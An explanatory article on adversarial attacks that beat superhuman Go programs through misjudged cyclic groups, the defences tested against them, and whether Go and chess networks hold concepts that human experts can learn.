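The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search still predicted KataGo's replies when it played other programs. Even so, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both playing at settings the team considers superhuman.

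People can use the attack more flexibly than the adversary can. The team's expert studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a custom version of KataGo, the strongest program available on KGS. The expert also won after giving that program a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. The expert also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each program used 100,000 visits, and other players have used the method against other programs, including FineArt and Sai.

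These results show that a person can learn the adversary's idea and apply it to new positions and new programs, so the adversary had found more than particular sequences of moves that confuse one set of weights. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and they did not test programs for other games.

### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions, one with a complete loop and one with the loop broken, by changing the colour of one or two stones or moving one stone by a point. This barely changed the score and did not alter which groups were alive or what the best moves were. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two positions very differently. Closing the loop therefore affects the evaluation directly, not through some other feature that usually comes with loops.

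The team then compared the activations layer by layer. In layer 25, they were similar for both positions of a pair, but in layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels also differed noticeably between the ordinary network and a version trained on cyclic positions when the team gave both the same cyclic position. The difference was fainter when the loop was safe, and it disappeared in a control pair where the altered stone did not affect whether there was a loop.

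This evidence comes from a handful of positions and shows where in the computation closed and broken loops separate, but not what the network computes wrongly. Unlike the study of Leela Zero's ladders, this one did not copy or remove the channels' activations, so the channels may only reflect a mistake that arises earlier. The networks that had trained on cyclic positions already differed clearly from the others at about layer 16, and more so from layer 21.

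### Why a loop might mislead the network

Wu has proposed that the network judges a group by passing information from stone to stone. In a chain with two ends, information about a liberty stops at the end, but in a loop it comes back to where it started, and the network has no way to detect that it has already counted that liberty. The loop in the diagram has one liberty, but if the information went round three times, the network could count three. The network would then treat loops as very safe whether or not they are.

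*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay with instructions for the attack, explains Wu's idea as a counting method that works for groups shaped like a tree, with branches that never rejoin. Consistent with this idea, it advises the attacker to start filling the loop's liberties even when the race looks lost by an accurate count, because the program will play elsewhere.

Wu's proposal is a hypothesis, and nobody has found such a counting procedure in the network's weights. KataGo receives current liberty counts as input, so the error would have to involve the liberties and eyes that the group can still gain or lose.

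Another explanation is that the training games contain too few captures of cyclic groups to correct the network's evaluation. These groups are rare in normal play, and in self-play both sides use the same network, so if it overrates loops, neither side tries to surround one. An adversary can find this weakness because it learns from KataGo's mistakes and doesn't need to play well otherwise. The two explanations are compatible, since the network may learn a rule that works for nearly all groups but fails on loops, and self-play may then fail to correct it.

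The adversary's development suggests that KataGo's difficulty extends beyond loops. About 40% of the way through training, the adversary was already beating KataGo playing without search by attacking large groups with few liberties, most of which were not cyclic. It surrounded them with single stones that KataGo could capture, and KataGo did not respond in time as the group ran out of liberties. This almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. Later, the adversary mainly targeted loops, which allowed deeper traps that also worked against search.

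### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to protect a Go program:

1. Training on chosen positions. In December 2022, Wu began to start 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked cyclic positions. They included nearly identical groups with different numbers of liberties or eyes. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as players found new kinds of loop.
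2. Rounds of attack and defence. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the cyclic adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play.
3. A different architecture. They replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a transformer designed for images, and trained it from scratch on games against itself.

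The first defence worked well against the original adversary, which soon lost nearly all its games. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the updated network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues tested later networks, which had more than twice as much of this training. For each defence, they trained new adversaries against the finished program:

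| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Chosen positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Chosen positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
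| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which does not involve a loop, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones in a shape where KataGo could normally capture one back. The adversary arranges the position so that this recapture would repeat an earlier state of the whole board, which the rules forbid. As a result, a group that had looked dead survives. KataGo's input marks the moves that this rule forbids, but its forecasts in these positions stay the same whether or not the rule applies. The rule almost never decides an ordinary game, so training does little to teach the network when it does. The trap is only two or three moves deep, and more search removes most of its effect.

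The nine-round defender learned to beat each adversary it trained against in over 95% of games with 256 visits, and it also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. The last adversary of the series then trained for longer than the others and won 42% of its games against the defender at 65,536 visits. Its total training took 26% as much computation as the defender's.

The separate adversary took less than 5% as much compute to train. It started from an early version that did not yet attack loops and discovered its own cyclic attack. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits but hardly any at 4,096, whereas the original adversary had quickly progressed to beating the undefended KataGo at higher visit counts. The defence therefore made attacks trained with little compute much less effective against a deep search, but did not remove the weakness.

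All the adversaries in the nine rounds attacked loops, but the loops differed in size, location and the stones inside them. Fights around a loop can also differ in the number of eyes and liberties each group has, so a great many variants are possible. People find them about equally easy to defend against. The network learned to handle each variant it encountered, but this did not reliably help it against the next. Finding new variants also took a lot of computation, with the attacking side using 18 times as much as the defending side over the nine rounds.

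### Convolution or self-play?

The open-source programs beaten by the original attack all used convolutional networks. In these networks, information about a large group has to pass along it step by step, as in Wu's hypothesis. If this limitation caused the errors, a transformer should be much better at judging loops.

Tseng and colleagues' transformer had 16 layers. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, estimates that it was "just shy of superhuman" with 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. With twice as many visits, it still lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it. Even the original adversary, which had never played a transformer before, won 2.5% of its games against this one when the transformer used 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged loops on boards as small as 11 × 11.

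So a network can have this weakness without convolution. The transformer and KataGo both learned by self-play, which makes self-play the most likely cause. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a network may explore too little if its only opponent matches it in strength and chooses moves the same way. It could then settle on a method of judging groups that fails badly on loops.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate self-play as the cause, because both programs are also deep neural networks that guide a tree search, and the team did not train a strong Go program by any other method for comparison. A transformer can connect distant points, but training may still lead it to judge groups step by step if that works in nearly all games. The team leaves open whether a much deeper transformer would do better. The nine-round defender encountered many loops in training and still failed on new variants,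 so the rarity of loops in self-play can't be the whole explanation.

Architecture seems to affect how severe the problem is. Ju and colleagues added transformer blocks to a convolutional network and tested it on 24 of the cyclic adversary's games. The probability that the attack would work fell from 70.4% to 23.9%, and the network's error in recognising loops fell from 2.58 to 1.07.

Training against many different opponents, as AlphaStar's league did, might find and remove such weaknesses. DeepNash's method, which aims for an equilibrium, might also do this. Tseng and colleagues proposed both approaches for Go but did not test them.

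### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo lost two games to Shin Jin-seo in July 2026, but as far as the reports show, a cyclic group did not cause either loss. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, Shin's two-stone handicap was worth about 17 points at the start. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours for the game. Shin opened with the Flying Dagger because it settles a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up, and not to exploit the old weakness. He then protected his lead and won by four and a half points.

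According to KataGo's public training log, the first official release with support for transformers came on 29 July 2026, a week after the match, and these networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The project began using them to generate its self-play games in late August. In September the developers reported that training problems were probably still holding the transformers back.

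The log's entries for 2025 and 2026 cover speed, strength, new data and larger boards, but not cyclic groups. The latest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues tested is from May 2024, and their own transformer was smaller and weaker than KataGo's networks. That transformer's losses are a reason to expect that the new transformers also misjudge cyclic groups, but only an adversary trained against them could show whether they do.

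## Do the networks hold patterns that people did not know?

Programs that misjudge loops have also played strong moves that professionals would hardly have considered. The best-known example is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Researchers have since looked for new ideas inside AlphaZero's chess network and for signs that Go professionals have learned from programs.

### Move 37

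AlphaGo, playing Black, placed a stone on the fifth line from the right edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth line. Go players call this a shoulder hit. They normally play it one line closer to the edge, because pressing from the fifth line lets the opponent take a lot of territory along the fourth. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play the move. That estimate reflects the policy network trained on human games, so the preference for the move must have come from the search and the value network.

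The surprise doesn't show that AlphaGo had a new concept. Players already had a name for this kind of move, and the search may have chosen it because particular sequences worked in that position. A concept should also help in other positions, and a single move can't show that it does.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) used KataGo to evaluate the game. AlphaGo's winning chances rose most sharply at move 50, not move 37. Lee played move 50, so the rise probably reflects a mistake on his part. A strong move need not raise a player's winning chances, because an accurate evaluation of the position before it already takes that move into account. KataGo's evaluations are therefore not evidence against the strength of move 37, but they don't suggest that it decided the game either.

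### Searching AlphaZero for new concepts

Probes like those of McGrath and colleagues can find only concepts that people have already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), looked for concepts without starting from a list written by people. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task, and represent it as a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in AlphaZero's activations. The journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

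Their method compares the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers with lines that it rates lower. If the preferred plan serves some concept, the positions along it should contain more of that concept. The team therefore solved

$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \sum_i |v_i| \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

where $\mathbf{z}_t^{+}$ and $\mathbf{z}_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line and of a worse one. Minimising the sum makes $\mathbf{v}$ sparse. As printed, a direction of all zeros would satisfy the condition, so the calculation presumably also requires some minimum difference.

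Suppose that difference is 1 and there are only two activations, (3, 1) in the preferred line and (1, 2) in the worse one. The condition becomes $2v_1 - v_2 \ge 1$. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is $\mathbf{v} = (0.5, 0)$, which ignores the second activation. Real problems have thousands of activations and many conditions, but they are convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

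The team added conditions from worse lines that branch off later, which makes $\mathbf{v}$ less likely to mix several ideas. They reversed the inequality for plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. They left out pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them could be arbitrary.

To favour advanced ideas, the researchers chose positions from AlphaZero's games in which two late versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. They worked mainly with layers 19 and 23. In layer 19, activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games. In layer 23, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw inputs varied in nearly the same number of directions for both, with 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for grandmasters' games.

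### Filtering for usefulness and novelty

Most directions found this way are useless or familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tests whether a concept can be taught to another network. For each direction, they collected other positions in which the preferred line satisfies the same conditions. As the student, they used the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's top move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to match the final version's policy on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

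In the plotted examples, 50 passes over a small set of concept positions taught a student as much about the concept as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. Students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. But the students trained on concept positions also improved more on random positions, so some of the benefit was general, perhaps because the concept positions were better training material.

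The second filter compares how well a concept can be rebuilt from directions that are common in human games and from directions that are common in AlphaZero's games:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i \mathbf{u}_i^{\text{human}} \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i \mathbf{u}_i^{\text{AZ}} \Big\rVert^2$$

Here the vectors $\mathbf{u}_i$ are the main directions in which activations vary in each set of games. The team kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions $k$ they tried. This test removed another 27.1%, leaving less than 2% of the original candidates.

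The novelty filter is lenient, because any positive score passes. It also favours AlphaZero's games, since the concepts came from positions in those games. And it measures which positions arise in human games, not what the players know, so it can miss an idea that a grandmaster understands but seldom gets the chance to use.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the concepts. The four participants were grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles. Each player got a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each round of solving had about four puzzles per concept. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct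 if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

There is no score for the middle stage because the players could see the solutions.

Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but this doesn't fit their counts. If each concept is one observation, these counts and the total gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32, which puts the average gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero rather than seven. The gain is still unlikely to be pure chance, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests. The first grandmaster, who started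 from zero, also accounts for 5 of the 11 additional solutions.

The cause of the gain is harder to establish because the study describes no control group. Such a group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, or taken both tests with no teaching in between. Without that comparison, the grandmasters may have improved because they practised this kind of puzzle, or because they noticed that the answer is often a quiet move that looks wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for unobvious moves. That is a fair point about chess in general, but matching AlphaZero's choice is a narrower skill. The student networks also improved outside the concept they had studied, so it would not be surprising if the grandmasters did too.

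One of the puzzles gives a better idea of what there was to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and only then retreats to e3. Provoking a weakness is a standard idea, but here it prepares a queen sacrifice several moves later, in which White gets only a knight and a bishop for the queen. White then stands better because the pawn's move to h6 has exposed Black's king, and would be lost if the pawn had not moved.

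Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move. In one line, White later sacrifices the pawn in front of its king to open the position. The grandmaster who was taught this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards, and described the idea in this puzzle as useful but "not natural".

Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They summarize the plans as using tactical threats to improve the placement of the pieces. They also linked the concept to space and recapturing, which people already have names for. They think AlphaZero differs from human players mainly in how it combines known ideas and when it applies them, with less regard for material. Poupart extended their approach to Leela, but players already know the features shown there, such as the protection of pieces.

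### How professional Go changed after AlphaGo

If programs hold useful patterns that people don't know, people who study with them should improve. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, said after losing 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017 that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

Professionals did improve soon afterwards. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of how elite chess players' decisions have changed, summarises Choi and colleagues' measurements for Go. The quality of professionals' moves was fairly stable until a free deep-learning program came out in early 2017. It then rose by over half a percentage point (presumably of winning probability) within a year, and levelled off at a gain of two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more.

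The same paper describes a natural experiment by Shin and colleagues that has a comparison group, which the grandmaster study lacked. Korean professionals doing military service had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers did. This is good evidence that the programs caused the improvement, although the players in the military may also have had less time to study and practise.

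Shin and colleagues reported in 2023 that professionals played better and tried more new moves after superhuman programs appeared, and that the newer moves tended to be better. They suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore, which may have improved their decisions. The same association would also appear if players had simply memorised new moves that a program recommended.

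Cerioli and colleagues looked at whole positions instead of single moves. They used professional games from 1980 to 2026, about 150 for every four years, and measured how strongly different parts of the board depend on each other. Each group of stones and each contested area is a node in a network. To find the links, they add a stone at a random empty point and let KataGo predict how the ownership of each part of the board changes. The link between nodes $i$ and $j$ has the weight

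$$w_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}/L_0}\,\left|\overline{\Delta_i \Delta_j}\right|\,\frac{\sqrt{E_i E_j}}{19}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, $L_0$ is a typical distance that shrinks as the board fills up, $\Delta_i$ is the change in ownership at node $i$, the bar is an average over several random stones, and $E_i$ depends on liberties or on the size of the area. The position's "tension" is the largest eigenvalue of the table of weights. Two nodes joined by a link of weight 1 have a tension of 1, and so do several separate pairs. Three nodes that are all linked to each other have a tension of 2. The measure is therefore high when many fights are connected.

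Tension was roughly level from 1980 to 2007, rose from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. After 2016 it was close to the tension in Leela Zero's games. Greater skill alone probably doesn't explain the rise, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger. Beginners get into many cramped local fights, which also score high on tension.

The timing casts doubt on the title's claim that AI taught people this, because the rise began eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee. Cerioli and colleagues point to early programs that used Monte Carlo tree search, such as Crazy Stone, but these were far weaker than professionals and unlikely to have changed professional play. AlphaGo may have sped up a trend that had other causes. The ownership predictions also all come from KataGo, so any errors it makes in judging groups affect the measure.

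### Copying moves or understanding them

A professional can play a program's opening without knowing why it works. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, gives an example of similar deference from before there were strong programs. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen criticised a fashionable eighth move, and professionals soon stopped playing it, although it had a respectable winning record.

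Beheim studied 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in opening moves. The main measures use only the first two moves of each game, so they can't detect new ideas later in the game. *Hybrid social learning* reports that agreement between human moves and those of an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero rose steeply from 2017, and suggests copying as a possible reason. Agreement had already been rising slowly in games from the past 300 years, long before there was a program to copy.

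Some evidence suggests that players have done more than copy the programs' moves. People could study AlphaGo's games from 2016, but the quality of their moves improved only when they had a program they could use to analyse any position. One would expect this if explanations help, though such a program also offers far more moves to memorise. In Cerioli and colleagues' data, modern professionals did not adopt the habit, seen in computer tournaments, of playing far from the previous move, even as the tension in their games rose. Shin and colleagues argue, as Beheim notes, that programs have improved players' reasoning and not just given them moves to repeat.

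None of these studies of Go tests understanding directly. A test could take a move that professionals learned from a program and change a distant stone so that the move no longer works. Players who had only memorised the move would still play it. The grandmaster study comes closest to such a test because its final puzzles were new to the players, but it had no control group, so it can't show that they understood a particular concept.

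### What would count as a new pattern

Whether the networks hold patterns that people did not know depends on how much a "pattern" has to include. Combined with search, the networks clearly evaluated many Go positions better than professionals did. Professionals who gained access to them improved, while those without access did not.

A new concept would have to meet stricter conditions:

1. It applies to many positions, including ones that nobody used to find it.
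2. Changing it inside the network changes the moves as predicted.
3. Experts did not already have it, even under another name.
4. People who learn it play better than people who get the same amount of other practice.

No case so far meets all four conditions. Move 37 does not meet the first. The new variation that AlphaGo Zero found for the 3-3 invasion doesn't either, because it is a corner sequence rather than a general idea. AlphaZero's chess concepts come closest. The student networks could apply them to new positions, and the grandmasters found some of the plans unfamiliar. But the filters don't test whether AlphaZero's moves depend on the directions, the plans combine ideas that players already had, and the teaching experiment can't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of practice.

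The player who beat KataGo by surrounding cyclic groups did learn a general idea from a network, and used it against several programs. But the idea exploits a weakness of the programs and would be of little use against a competent human.
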